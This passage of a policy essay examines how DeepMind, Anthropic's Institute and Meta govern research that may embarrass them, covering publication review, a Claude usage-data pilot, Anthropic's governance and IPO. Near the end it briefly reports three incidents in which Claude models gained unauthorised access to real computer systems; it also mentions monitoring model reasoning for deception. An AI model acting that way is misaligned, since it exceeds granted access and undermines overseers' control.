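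DeepMind lost more of its separate identity in August 2026, when co-founder Demis Hassabis stepped down as chief executive and became chairman. Google did not appoint another chief executive. Koray Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations as a senior vice president, reporting to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Three DeepMind engineers told Nolan that this moved power to Google's headquarters in California. Google denied this and said the laboratory would keep separate leadership and "research autonomy". After the failed talks, however, Google can withdraw that autonomy whenever it chooses.

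### The release rules of 2025

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had made it harder for researchers to publish. Its sources were seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). The new rules included a six-month embargo on certain papers and a requirement for several approvals, according to *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025). The embargo covered strategically sensitive work on generative AI and was meant to stop competitors from benefiting.

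Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reported that researchers also said DeepMind had held back work showing that Google's models performed worse than others, or exposing weaknesses in OpenAI's models. DeepMind responded that it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to wider research, but it did not say whether unflattering results were harder to get through review.

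An embargo makes sense for a new training method, which competitors could copy, but it is much harder to defend for evidence that Gemini performs badly, because competitors can test the public version. DeepMind reportedly withheld results about OpenAI, which suggests that it was protecting more than its own image. It may have wanted to avoid a public fight with a rival, but users of either company's models would have benefited from the information.

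That same week DeepMind published a 145-page paper on AGI safety, with Legg among its authors. According to Fortune (2025), the paper warned that AGI could cause "severe harm" and raised the possibility of human extinction. Its release shows that the company does not hide all bad news about AI. But a warning about a future technology that many companies are building does little damage to Google in particular, whereas a study of a fault in Gemini might drive customers away.

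Carlini had by then left for Anthropic, partly because he was frustrated by how hard it was to publish at the merged laboratory (Willison, *Career Update*). Other researchers may have felt the same. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) cites figures from the data company Zeki showing that DeepMind hired about 12 researchers and engineers for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but only about two by the third quarter of 2026. Zeki's founder links the decline partly to the publication rules. Employees also mentioned low morale and the chance to get shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before those companies went public, so the effect of the rules is hard to isolate.

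### New work on the economics of AGI

DeepMind hired people to study what AGI would do to society while it tightened its publication rules. In January 2026 it advertised for a chief AGI economist, who would use simulations to study scarcity, wealth and power after AGI. The work would "inform GDM's strategy", according to the advertisement quoted in Business Today's *Google DeepMind to study how economies function after AGI*. DonanımHaber's *Google DeepMind* reported that the economist would report directly to Legg, a scientist rather than a government affairs executive. Alex Imas is now director of AGI economics, which appears to be the same job.

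Jacobs and Imas (2026), in *Economic Policy for AGI*, evaluate eleven policies for managing economic disruption on criteria such as feasibility and whether they would still work if AI developed differently than expected. A longer paper of the same title covers 24 policies and considers scenarios from mild disruption to an economy that barely needs human workers. It favours targeted industrial policy and a negative income tax, under which the government pays people whose income falls below a set level. An automated system of several agents did the evaluation, so the conclusions depend partly on how well the agents judge policies.

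This is closer to open-ended policy research than OpenAI's reports on its business customers. It does not test the publication rules much, though, because a negative income tax does not reflect badly on Google. A study of whether companies that adopt Gemini hire fewer young people would be a better test.

The essay by Jacobs and Imas now appears on the website of the DeepMind Institute, which Google launched on 16 September 2026. Curi (2026) reports in *Google, DeepMind launch institute to explore AGI* that the institute is meant as a forum for researchers from Google, DeepMind and elsewhere. Legg, Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, wrote the institute's introduction. In another essay there, Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan argue that developers should keep AI models' written reasoning readable so that people can monitor it for deception. Google could find that advice inconvenient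 if less readable reasoning turned out to work better.

### What review is for

Companies have good reasons to review papers before releasing them. A paper can give competitors the details of a training method, describe an unfixed security flaw, expose users' personal data, or be wrong. Even Brundage, who found OpenAI's limits on publishing too tight, accepted that a company needs some limits.

Reviewers can address each of these problems narrowly, by removing the secret, waiting until engineers fix the flaw, taking out the personal data or correcting the mistake. Sometimes the finding itself is a trade secret, such as a much cheaper way to train a model, but this will be rare in policy research. A study can report that AI agents are replacing junior staff without explaining how the agents were built. If the number of users is confidential, the study can give percentages.

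Publication review can do harm even when it blocks few papers. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer, for its article *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, that review at the company affected which projects people were willing to start, since nobody wants to spend months on something they can't publish. Another former OpenAI researcher said that claims about how good AI would be had to meet a much lower standard than claims about its downsides.

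In a hypothetical case, researchers plan 200 studies, half of which would reflect well on the company and half badly. Reviewers block 10% of the favourable studies and 40% of the unfavourable ones. That leaves 90 favourable and 60 unfavourable studies, so 60% of published results are favourable instead of 50%. Now suppose the researchers expect this and never start half of the studies likely to turn out badly. Reviewers block 20 of the 50 remaining unfavourable studies, and the favourable share rises to 75%. The published results are more skewed than before, even though the number of blocked papers has fallen from 50 to 30.

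A company that wants people to believe its research has to accept some results it dislikes, though some executives would argue that the company should decide what to say because it pays for the research and puts its name on it. Microsoft accepted such a result in 2018. Gebru worked there when she co-wrote the face-analysis study, which criticised Microsoft's own software. A product manager questioned her about it, but the company published a contrite statement, and its research laboratory promoted press coverage of the study on its homepage.

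### Rules that would prevent a veto

The disputes at Google and DeepMind suggest several rules:

- Reviewers may object only on grounds in a written list, such as trade secrets, security, privacy and errors of fact or law. Tone and reputation are not on it.
- They must ask for the smallest change that solves the problem, and researchers may tell readers that the company removed something. OpenAI's agreement with Apollo works roughly this way.
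- Reviewers give their names and their reasons in writing, and the researchers can reply.
- Reviewers have a deadline, after which the researchers may publish. Gebru had to give two weeks' notice, but the policy staff faced no similar limit.
- Public relations and lobbying staff may see a paper early so that they can prepare for questions, but they have no vote.
- Outside experts settle disputes about quality. For "Stochastic Parrots", the conference's reviewers could have done this.
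- Each paper states who vetted it and how, as some founding editors of an AI ethics journal proposed in April 2021.

The rule about written reasons would probably meet the most resistance. If a lawyer writes that a paper must drop a finding about copyrighted text, a copyright holder may later use that note in court, so a company has a reason to deliver its objections by phone. Google gave a different reason for not sending Gebru the document: managers feared she would spread it around the company. In either case, she could not respond properly to criticism she was not allowed to read.

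These rules would help little if executives could suspend them for a difficult paper. DeepMind's founders were promised an ethics board but had no public means of enforcing that promise. A company could instead write the rules into researchers' contracts or let an outside auditor inspect the record of blocked and altered papers, though it could still decline to fund the next study.

### The record on the seven conditions

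Google's Ethical AI team had more freedom to choose its research questions than to publish its findings. DeepMind has a stronger tradition of independent science, but its formal protections are hard to verify and mostly depend on Google's goodwill.

| Condition | Google's Ethical AI team, to early 2021 | DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting line | Its leaders reported to Bengio, a research manager under Dean. | The economist's post reports to Legg. The laboratory's head now reports to Google's chief executive. |
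| Power to stop publication | Executives ordered staff to withdraw a paper. Legal, policy and public relations staff reviewed sensitive topics. | The Financial Times reported multiple approvals and a six-month embargo on some papers. |
| Security of money | Google kept paying for responsible-AI work but removed both of the team's leaders within three months. | Google pays. The founders' attempt to secure a separate structure failed. |
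| Access to data | Staff could study Google's products, but a meeting on the future of language models left them out. | It is unclear what internal records the policy and economics staff can use. |
| Route to decisions | The team changed Gmail and helped limit face recognition. | The AGI Safety Council makes recommendations. Outsiders can seldom tell what happens to them. |
| Separation from lobbying | Weak, because policy staff took part in reviewing research. | A scientist oversees the economist, but the work also informs company strategy. |
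| Protection of staff | Weak. Gebru lost her job after challenging the review. | Some staff are seeking union recognition. Turner's objections inside the company had no effect. |

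## Anthropic's research institute and the company's legal structure

DeepMind's founders tried for three years to put legal limits on Google's control of their laboratory and failed, but Anthropic's founders wrote limits into their own company's legal structure. The law requires Anthropic's directors to weigh a public purpose against profit, and trustees with no financial stake in the company choose most of those directors. In March 2026, Anthropic also combined its research on AI's effects on society into the Anthropic Institute. Anthropic is therefore a favorable case for testing whether a legal structure can protect research that is awkward for an AI company.

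The company's legal structure protects the Institute less than one might hope, because the trust can choose directors but cannot approve budgets or papers. The Institute's best protection is probably that one of the company's founders runs it, though this also gives outsiders a reason to question its independence.

### The Institute and its agenda

Jack Clark, one of the seven founders, runs the Institute as Head of Public Benefit. He took charge of three existing teams: the Frontier Red Team, which tests the limits of what the company's models can do; Societal Impacts, which studies how people use them; and Economic Research, which tracks their effect on jobs and the economy. The staff have also begun to forecast AI progress and study how powerful AI will affect the legal system.

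Anthropic gave no headcount when it announced the Institute, but it named three recruits. Matt Botvinick, a former research director at Google DeepMind, leads the work on AI and the rule of law. Anton Korinek, an economist on leave from the University of Virginia, studies how transformative AI could change economic activity. Zoë Hitzig, who had resigned from OpenAI a month earlier over its advertisements, joined to connect the economic research to model training. Her job could give Anthropic's economists a say in how the company builds its products, which OpenAI's economists don't obviously have.

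Anthropic's Public Policy team has its own head, Sarah Heck, who previously ran the company's external affairs and had worked at the White House National Security Council. The company expanded her team at the same time and planned its first Washington office. This structure separates policy work from the Institute's research more clearly than OpenAI's does, since OpenAI's Global Affairs department publishes its economists' studies. But Anthropic did not say whom Clark or Heck reports to, and both presumably answer to the same few people. It also promised that the Institute's findings would inform the whole company's actions, but did not explain how.

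The Institute published its research agenda in May 2026. According to a summary by The Insider, a Russian-language news site, the agenda covers four areas: the economy, security threats, AI's interaction with society, and the use of AI to speed up AI development. The Institute's economists ask whether AI will bring mass unemployment or unprecedented productivity growth, and whether governments could control how fast AI spreads through each industry, roughly as central banks use monetary policy to steer the economy. On security, the agenda raises the idea of a crisis hotline between countries or companies, like the one between Washington and Moscow in the Cold War. In the fourth area, the researchers plan to develop measurements that would give early warning of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever better successors.

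The answers to some of these questions could hurt Anthropic's business. A government that could slow the spread of AI in, say, accounting would reduce the company's sales there. An early warning of recursive self-improvement might lead regulators to step in just as the company's research was going well. Hitzig complained that OpenAI had stopped asking such questions. Anthropic is at least asking them, though doing so poses little risk to the company until somebody publishes an answer.

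### What only the builders know

Anthropic's main argument for doing this research itself is that frontier developers have information nobody else has. The argument is most convincing for research on what happens inside the company. For example, Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI development work, which no university could have measured.

Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, soon included the figure in a list of nine criticisms of Anthropic, which Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) summarised in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. This use of the finding against the company was predictable. But the figure is also good news for investors. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz's reading of the company's share-sale filing, describes recursive self-improvement as the core of Anthropic's business plan and notes the company's claim that it would lose to its rivals without it.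 Publishing the figure is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic would publish one that only harmed the company.

The argument is weaker for records of how customers use Claude. Only builders have these records, but they could let other people study them. Anthropic concedes that when AI companies analyse their own data, the results "often answer the lab's questions" and not those of outside researchers. Outsiders can study public collections of conversations, but these overrepresent casual use. So the builders' exclusive access to usage records is as good a reason to share them with outsiders as to do the research in-house.

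### Three outside groups study Claude's users

In August 2026 Anthropic published the results of a pilot that gave outsiders some of that access. Its Societal Impacts team had worked since February with the Social and Language Technologies Lab at Stanford, the Human Information Processing Lab at Oxford, and METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Anthropic believes the pilot's studies were the first public, independent studies of an AI company's own usage data.

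The groups used Anthropic Insights, a tool that lets people study conversations without reading them. A researcher writes a question, such as what type of guidance the user is asking for. Claude reads a sample of conversations and answers the question for each one. Software sorts similar answers into clusters, and Claude writes a short description of each. The researcher receives only the descriptions and the number of conversations in each cluster. To protect privacy, the tool drops any cluster with too few conversations or accounts.

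Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) gives enough detail to show who controlled each step:

| Step | Who controlled it |
|---|---|
| Choosing the research groups | Anthropic, which picked groups it already knew |
| Research questions and study design | The outside groups, with technical advice from Anthropic |
| Legal and privacy approval | Anthropic |
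| Choosing which accounts and dates to sample | Anthropic |
| Running the analysis | Anthropic, on its own servers and at its own expense |
| Removing results before the groups saw them | Anthropic's Societal Impacts team |
| Analysis and conclusions | The outside groups, which had about 60 days to produce a first write-up |
| Review of the write-ups | Anthropic, on four grounds |

The four grounds were users' privacy, information that could help people misuse Claude, confidential company information, and accuracy. The groups could otherwise publish whatever they found, even if it was inconvenient for the company. Anthropic's privacy rules give the example that if many users seek advice on how to cheat on their partners, that is a research result and not a reason to withhold data. These terms are close to the rules that would have prevented Google's dispute with Gebru, because reviewers cannot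 object to a paper's tone or its effect on the company's reputation. Accuracy is the ground that a company could most easily interpret too broadly, but Anthropic says it invoked accuracy only to correct descriptions of how its tool works.

Anthropic had more discretion earlier in the process, when it checked the clusters before passing them on. It withheld or edited those that described how users had got around its safeguards, and told the researchers why. For Stanford, it withheld or edited 1.9% of the open-ended clusters it reviewed. Those clusters covered about 10,700 of 250,000 conversations (4.28%), compared with 3.85% of conversations for Oxford and 2.96% for METR.

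According to a footnote, Oxford's figure omits one question whose results Anthropic removed. Anthropic's staff strongly suspected that bad wording had produced misleading descriptions. They may well have been right, since the tool is sensitive to wording and nobody could check the descriptions against the conversations. But the company alone made a decision that left an outside group with no answer to one of its questions, when an independent reviewer could have settled the matter.

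### What the groups found, and how far to trust it

Each group received results from about 250,000 conversations in April and May 2026. Stanford found that people delegated consequential tasks, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo, in more than half of them. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly do such work themselves. People were most likely to bring these tasks to Claude when they wanted professional guidance, particularly on legal or financial questions. In nearly three-quarters of conversations, the person set the direction and Claude assisted.

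The other two groups had only early results in August. Oxford found that users were more positive when Claude was warm, and that they pushed back when it refused or disagreed. METR studied conversations in Claude Code, the company's programming tool, and found that newer models seemed to save people more time than older ones did.

METR's result depends on Claude's estimates of how long each task would have taken without AI. METR compared such estimates with known times from an earlier study of developers and found a correlation. But a correlation can't rule out consistent exaggeration. Suppose a task takes an hour without AI and half an hour with it, so the true speed-up is twofold. If Claude's estimate for the task without AI is two hours, and its estimates for all the other tasks are also double the true times, the apparent speed-up is fourfold and the correlation is still perfect. A comparison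 between two models would be less affected, as long as the exaggeration was the same for both.

Oxford's study has a different weakness. When Anthropic first tested the tool, about 3% of conversations did not clearly match the description of their cluster, which is a good result. But the test covered only descriptions of what the conversations were about, not the judgments about users' feelings or Claude's behaviour that Oxford wanted to study.

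The tool also tends to overstate problems. Anthropic instructed Claude to describe harmful behaviour clearly when naming clusters, so ordinary agreement with a user can be labelled "uncritical sycophancy". If a researcher asks what went wrong in each conversation, Claude will find something wrong in every one unless it has the option of answering "nothing". Anthropic therefore advises against using cluster sizes to estimate how common a harm is. That advice is sound, but the company could also use it to answer any alarming result.

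The pilot's main limitation as policy research is its sample. Anthropic included only people on its free and individual paid plans, and left out business accounts and software that connects to Claude directly. A firm replacing its junior office staff with AI agents would probably use a business account or that kind of software. Each study also drew a new random sample, so researchers could not follow the same people over several months. The groups could therefore learn what people ask Claude to do, but not who lost work as a result.

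To test its privacy protections, Anthropic gave specialists at Imperial College London two weeks to identify users from the data. They could not, though they did link one cluster to a popular open-source project. Anthropic also published the data that each group had received, so anyone can check the groups' conclusions against the clusters, though only Anthropic can check whether the clusters match the conversations.

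The pilot gave outsiders more freedom than OpenAI's data release two months later, which provided totals in categories OpenAI had chosen, but it was open to fewer people. Anthropic found the pilot slow and expensive to run. The company has invited researchers to express interest but hasn't promised how many more studies it will support.

### Two of Anthropic's own studies

In related work on the same programming tool, the Institute's economists analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. They asked whether people with no formal coding experience can direct an AI agent through complex technical work. The title, "Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise", suggests that knowing the subject still helps. METR had proposed a similar study, so Anthropic put the two teams in touch, and it thought both studies improved. If METR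 disagrees with the company's economists, readers will learn something they could not have learned from either study alone. Agreement would be slightly less informative than if the teams had had no contact.

Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) relied on a survey instead of company records. Of 1,260 social scientists who answered in February and March, 81% had tried chatbots in their research, but only 20% had adopted coding agents. The survey also found twice as many users of coding agents among researchers with typically male names. Respondents may be keener on AI than their colleagues, in which case the real shares are lower. A competitor could have run this survey, so it provides little evidence about the value of working inside an AI company. Its results also don't threaten sales, since the other 80% might become customers.

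### Who controls the company

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation whose stated purpose is the responsible development of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a US company files before selling shares to the public, its directors must balance this purpose against the financial interests of stockholders and the interests of people the company's conduct affects.

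The law does not tell directors how much weight to give each. Anthropic warned investors that it might delay or abandon profitable opportunities, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* noted, and the structure makes such a choice easier to defend but does not require it. In Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, only stockholders with a large enough holding can sue over how directors strike this balance, so a researcher whose study the company cancelled could not bring such a suit as a researcher.

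The Long-Term Benefit Trust is the more unusual part of Anthropic's legal structure. Anthropic says the Trust has five trustees with expertise in areas such as AI safety, national security and public policy, and that its arrangements insulate them from any financial interest in the company. Anthropic chose the first trustees, and the Trust's original rules let trustees elect their successors. The Trust holds a special class of stock that lets it elect and remove four of the seven directors. It can't dismiss the chief executive, but it could replace directors who refused to do so.

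The founders gained a power of their own in 2026. Before then they had no extra votes, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. The company now has five classes of stock:

| Class | Main holders | Power |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors | One vote per share |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of votes on general matters, including the election of directors whom the Trust does not choose |
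| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Votes on a few special matters |
| N | Business partners, including Google and Amazon | No votes unless the law requires them |

Each of the seven founders has one vote on how to use the Class F share, so any four of them control it, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* pointed out. They would begin to lose this power only if five of them left. International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* reports that it starts to lapse when fewer than three founders have remained for 90 days in a row, and that a 450-day transition follows.

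### Can shareholders overrule the Trust?

When Anthropic set up the Trust, a large enough majority of stockholders could rewrite its terms without the trustees' consent. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by advisers who had worked on the design, calls this "a kind of failsafe". The required majority was to grow as the technology became more powerful and the company gained experience.

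Critics saw the failsafe as a way to make the Trust meaningless. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post from the blog AI Lab Watch, argued that Anthropic had not published the terms or shown that the Trust could do anything stockholders disliked. The complaint was fair, since the company often cited the Trust as evidence of its good intentions. But Anthropic also had a reasonable case for the failsafe, because it had called the Trust an experiment and investors would be unwise to give a board majority to five people whom nobody could ever overrule.

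The S-1 answers part of the complaint, because ordinary investors cannot outvote the Trust or the founders. But by Mowshowitz's reading, the founders can still overrule the Trust if the employees vote with them, and employees' voting power depends almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity. Requiring support from staff who have given up part of their wealth is a better safeguard than a vote of investors, though it would be less reassuring if staff and founders both wanted to go faster than the trustees. Mowshowitz also thinks the Trust looks like a body for good corporate governance in general rather than AI safety in particular.

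The trustees' independence from the founders is hard to judge from public statements. When Zachary Robinson, chief executive of the Centre for Effective Altruism, left the Trust, Anthropic quoted him as saying he admired its leaders' commitment to safety. He was well placed to know, but people rarely criticize a company in its own announcements.

### What the structure does for research

Suppose the Institute finished a study showing that businesses hire fewer young people after adopting Claude, and managers wanted to hold it back until Congress voted on a tax. The trustees might never hear about it. If they did, they could speak to the directors or, in theory, replace the ones who sided with the managers, but removing directors over one paper would be far out of proportion. Stockholders don't vote on individual papers. So the decision would stay with the managers, as it would at OpenAI or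 Google.

The board has a safety and risk committee, which might be a more practical route for a complaint. According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), its members are Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The committee's name suggests it would take an interest in a dangerous model, but it is less clear whether it would do the same for a delayed study of young people's jobs.

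Anthropic's structure protects the research budget better than an ordinary company's would, but doesn't guarantee it. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) suggests that the structure could shield long-term research from investors who want faster returns, while concentrating authority in a few people. Shareholders of an ordinary company could elect directors who would close a team that earns nothing, whereas Anthropic's shareholders can't do so without the founders or the Trust. But if the founders lost interest in the Institute, its staff would have no right to continue their work.

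Anthropic can afford the Institute and would not be forced to cut its budget. Even if the Institute had 100 researchers who each cost $1 million a year, a generous assumption, the total would be $100 million a year. Anthropic took in that much about every 13 hours in the third quarter of 2026, when its revenue was $16.96 billion.

Clark's position also helps with the budget, since few heads of research have a seventh of the votes in the group that controls general stockholder decisions. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists him with about 242 million shares, including some options, which would be worth around $20 billion at the price Anthropic set for its share sale. He is the person best able to defend the Institute against the company, but he would also lose more than almost anyone if one of its findings drove the share price down. This doesn't show that he would suppress a damaging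 study.

### The share sale of November 2026

Anthropic published its S-1 filing on 26 October, set a price range of $70 to $78 a share on 10 November, and settled on $83 on 18 November. Trading began the next day. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that the sale raised $81.3 billion, more than any previous initial public offering.

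Anthropic has money to spare, but it has promised to spend far more. Its commitments for purchases and leases, mostly for computing, total about $895 billion, of which $69.8 billion is due within a year. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, which gives Google a direct interest in Anthropic's growth. The founders' votes protect them from shareholders who dislike their decisions, but the company must still pay its bills, so a study that threatened sales would be unwelcome.

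Going public may also slow publication. Investors can sue a listed company that misleads them, and a striking result about job losses or a dangerous model might move the share price. Lawyers therefore have a new reason to review the Institute's papers before publication. Employees can sell some of their shares from the first day of trading, so researchers also have a personal interest in when papers are published.

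On the day of the listing, Dario Amodei, the chief executive, promised that Anthropic would take as long as it needed to be confident that its systems were safe. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* quotes him as adding, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure." Breaking such a clear public promise would embarrass him, but the company had already weakened a more formal promise on the same subject earlier in the year.

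### The rewritten safety policy

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out what the company will do as its models become more dangerous. Under earlier versions, Anthropic committed to slow down or stop if it could not show that the risks were acceptable, whatever its competitors did. The third version, from February 2026, dropped that unilateral commitment. Calvin criticized this change, as well as a separate "frontier compliance framework", which he called weaker because it has no binding provisions on how Anthropic uses its models internally.

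Amodei defended both changes in a long public reply to Calvin, saying that the company needed flexibility. There is a reasonable case for this, since a company that stops alone may hand the lead to a less careful competitor, and a rule written before anyone has seen a new model can require the wrong thing. He also argues more broadly that Anthropic pushes the industry towards better practice by example, and that its example has much more influence when the company is among the leaders.

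But this argument can justify almost any decision that keeps the company competitive. It is also partly factual, so researchers could check whether competitors copied Anthropic's precautions, how quickly, and whether they did so more often when Anthropic was ahead. The Institute opened a month after the rewrite, so it can't have had a say as an institute, though its teams already existed. It would be valuable for its staff to study whether the old commitment had influenced other companies, and a negative finding would be a good test of their freedom.

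Amodei's promise on listing day resembles the commitment the company gave up, but it lets Anthropic decide when it is confident enough. Mowshowitz found a more limited position in the S-1, that the company will accept embedded evaluators but will slow AI progress only if the rest of the industry does too. The two positions are compatible, since a company can take care over each model while still trying to keep up with competitors. But investors and the public may interpret them quite differently.

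### The leaked bill

A draft federal bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress leaked in October 2026. Mowshowitz described it as a variation on an existing proposal, the Frontier Act, stronger in some ways and weaker in others. The main dispute was over preemption, the replacement of state laws by a federal law. Calvin objected that the draft would override significant parts of state law, with wording that seemed intended to stop states from blocking dangerous AI systems. He also thought the federal government would find it extremely hard to block a company's models under the bill, though he acknowledged that it contained good provisions. Mowshowitz was not sure the bill would be better than passing nothing.

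Amodei accepted that the company could have handled this better and took responsibility. In Anthropic's defence, he said it had played a key role in passing SB 53, a California AI safety law, when supporting regulation was politically risky, and had argued for a stronger version than the one that passed. That record compares well with OpenAI's opposition to California's SB 1047. It also makes the draft harder to explain, unless Anthropic believed that a single federal law would work better than a state law it had helped to write. That view is respectable, but it is also convenient for many companies.

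A company should keep its researchers apart from its lobbyists for disputes like this one. It is still unclear what the public would lose if federal law replaced state rules, and the Institute has people who study AI and the law. If they published a paper concluding that the draft went too far, that would be strong evidence that the separation works. Publishing nothing on the question would be weaker evidence that it doesn't, since they may have been busy with other work.

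Another item on Calvin's list shows how easily the two kinds of work mix. In July Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. It later wrote to Congress that these were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" of tests, and not a sign that the models had bad goals. It then retreated from that claim. Why the models did this is a research question, and the company gave legislators the more reassuring answer before it had enough evidence for it.

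### Findings that cost something

Amodei answered Calvin's list with his own list of things Anthropic had done in the past year at a commercial cost. Besides SB 53, it included strict limits on what its models will say about biology, a delay to its Mythos model, support for controls on chip exports, a refusal to sell to Chinese companies, a dispute with the Pentagon, and a gift of 5% of the company's stock to a public benefit fund. Mowshowitz agreed that these had been expensive, but thought that other considerations had forced Anthropic's decision in several cases.

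Most of these are decisions, not research findings. The biology limits come closest to an example of a finding that cost the company money. Amodei said that Anthropic had tightened them after worrying results in trials of how much its models could help people make biological weapons, and after it had seen and blocked possible attempts at misuse. If his account is right, research led Anthropic to restrict its models in a way that presumably denies legitimate biologists some useful answers and loses the company some of their business. But Amodei, the chief executive, was defending the company when he said this, and he did not estimate the lost sales.

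The disclosure of the July incidents also counts in Anthropic's favour, since it gave critics and legislators plenty of material. The pilot does too, to a lesser extent, because Stanford's finding that people bring consequential legal and financial questions to Claude could interest lawyers suing the company.

Much of the remaining evidence comes from Anthropic, including the terms of the pilot and the 26% figure for AI development. Outsiders have checked some of the company's other claims. According to Mowshowitz, METR questioned the methods behind one of Anthropic's risk reports but agreed that the risk was low. METR's agreement is more useful to readers than the same conclusion in an Institute paper would have been, because METR was free to disagree.

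### The record on the seven conditions

Anthropic's researchers have a more powerful leader and are more clearly separated from lobbyists than researchers at OpenAI or Google. However, Anthropic offered its best publication terms to outsiders.

| Condition | Record of the Anthropic Institute |
|---|---|
| Reporting line | A co-founder, Clark, heads the Institute. Anthropic did not name his manager when it announced the post. |
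| Power to stop publication | Outside groups in the pilot accepted review on four stated grounds. For its own staff, the company promised candid reporting but announced no right to publish. |
| Security of money | The company can easily afford the work, and outside shareholders can't force a cut. Neither the Trust nor the public benefit purpose guarantees a budget. |
| Access to data | Strong for staff. The outside groups saw only clusters, from consumer accounts. |
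| Route to decisions | Clark is close to the other founders, and Hitzig's job links economics to model training. Anthropic described no formal procedure. |
| Separation from lobbying | Research and Public Policy have different heads. No published disagreement has yet tested the distance between them. |
| Protection of staff | The legal structure protects the founders' control, not the jobs of individual researchers, and shares give staff a financial reason to avoid bad news. |

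## Meta's election study and its internal research in court

Six years before Anthropic let outside groups study its users, Meta let academics study its own users on a larger scale. Meta is mainly a social media company, but its 2020 election study is a closely documented trial of rules for independent research inside a technology company. The academics examined how Facebook and Instagram affected the US presidential election, and Meta gave up the power to block their findings. It kept that power over its in-house research on harm to young people. Some of that research still became public through leaks and lawsuits, and former employees say Meta's lawyers then began to stop or edit such studies.

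### The rules of the election study

Joshua Tucker of New York University and Talia Stroud of the University of Texas led the project's academic team and picked most of its other members. Meta limited the project to scholars already connected with Social Science One, a body that had previously arranged access to Facebook's data. Michael Wagner, a journalism professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison and the project's independent observer, said one could argue that Meta had vetted these scholars in advance. Some of the scholars were longtime critics of the company.

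Wagner joined in June 2020. He sat in on about 350 online meetings, conducted 41 interviews, and read emails, drafts and the journals' reviews of the papers. He published his assessment in *Science* in 2023 and discussed it at length with Hendrix (2023) in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*.

Meta paid for the study, but the academics took no money from the company. They also chose not to become temporary Meta employees, which is a common way for professors to get a platform's raw data, so Meta's researchers handled the records of individual users. The academics could check the code and watch on a shared screen while a Meta colleague ran it.

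Before the data were available, the team registered a plan of what it would measure and how. Anyone can compare the finished paper with the plan, which makes it harder to hunt for a convenient result afterwards. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, explain that the lead academic authors had the final say on the plan and the text. Meta could not block any result, but it could refuse requests that threatened users' privacy or broke a legal obligation. The rules barred its executives from seeing the findings until a few weeks before publication.

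Under these terms nobody at Meta could have ordered the academics to withdraw a paper, as Google's Megan Kacholia ordered Timnit Gebru to do that November. Lawyers can still interpret a legal veto broadly, but that does not seem to have happened here. Several of the researchers, and Wagner, told Columbia Journalism Review that Meta supplied virtually all the data they asked for and did not try to influence the research.

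### Two experiments on the news feed

The first four papers came out in July 2023. In one experiment, Nyhan and colleagues tested whether people become less hostile to their political opponents if they see less from people who agree with them. They recruited 23,377 American adults on Facebook and randomly assigned them to two groups. From 24 September to 23 December 2020, Facebook gave a lower ranking in one group's feeds to all content from friends, pages and groups that its software predicted shared the user's politics. The other group's feeds did not change.

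On a typical day, people with the ordinary feed saw 267 items, including 143 from like-minded sources. People with the altered feed saw 255, including 92 from like-minded sources, and they also saw less uncivil language and less content from sources that had repeatedly posted misinformation. But surveys after the election found no measurable difference between the groups on any of eight measures, including dislike of the other party, extreme views and belief in false claims. The sample was large enough to rule out effects bigger than 0.12 standard deviations, which would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 55th.

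*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) tested a simpler change over the same three months. The researchers replaced some participants' usual feed, in which software chooses and orders the posts, with one that showed the newest posts first. The study included roughly 23,000 people on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram. People with the newest-first feed saw more political and untrustworthy content on both platforms, and less uncivil content on Facebook. Again, their polarization and political knowledge did not change significantly.

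Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, wrote that the papers added to research showing "little evidence that key features of Meta's platforms alone cause harmful 'affective' polarization". Tech Policy Press' *The Politics of Social Media Research* reports that the academics disagreed with the company's account of their results. *Science* also objected, and Wagner agreed with the journal. He pointed out that no serious researcher had claimed that social media alone caused polarization, so evidence against that claim was little help to Meta.

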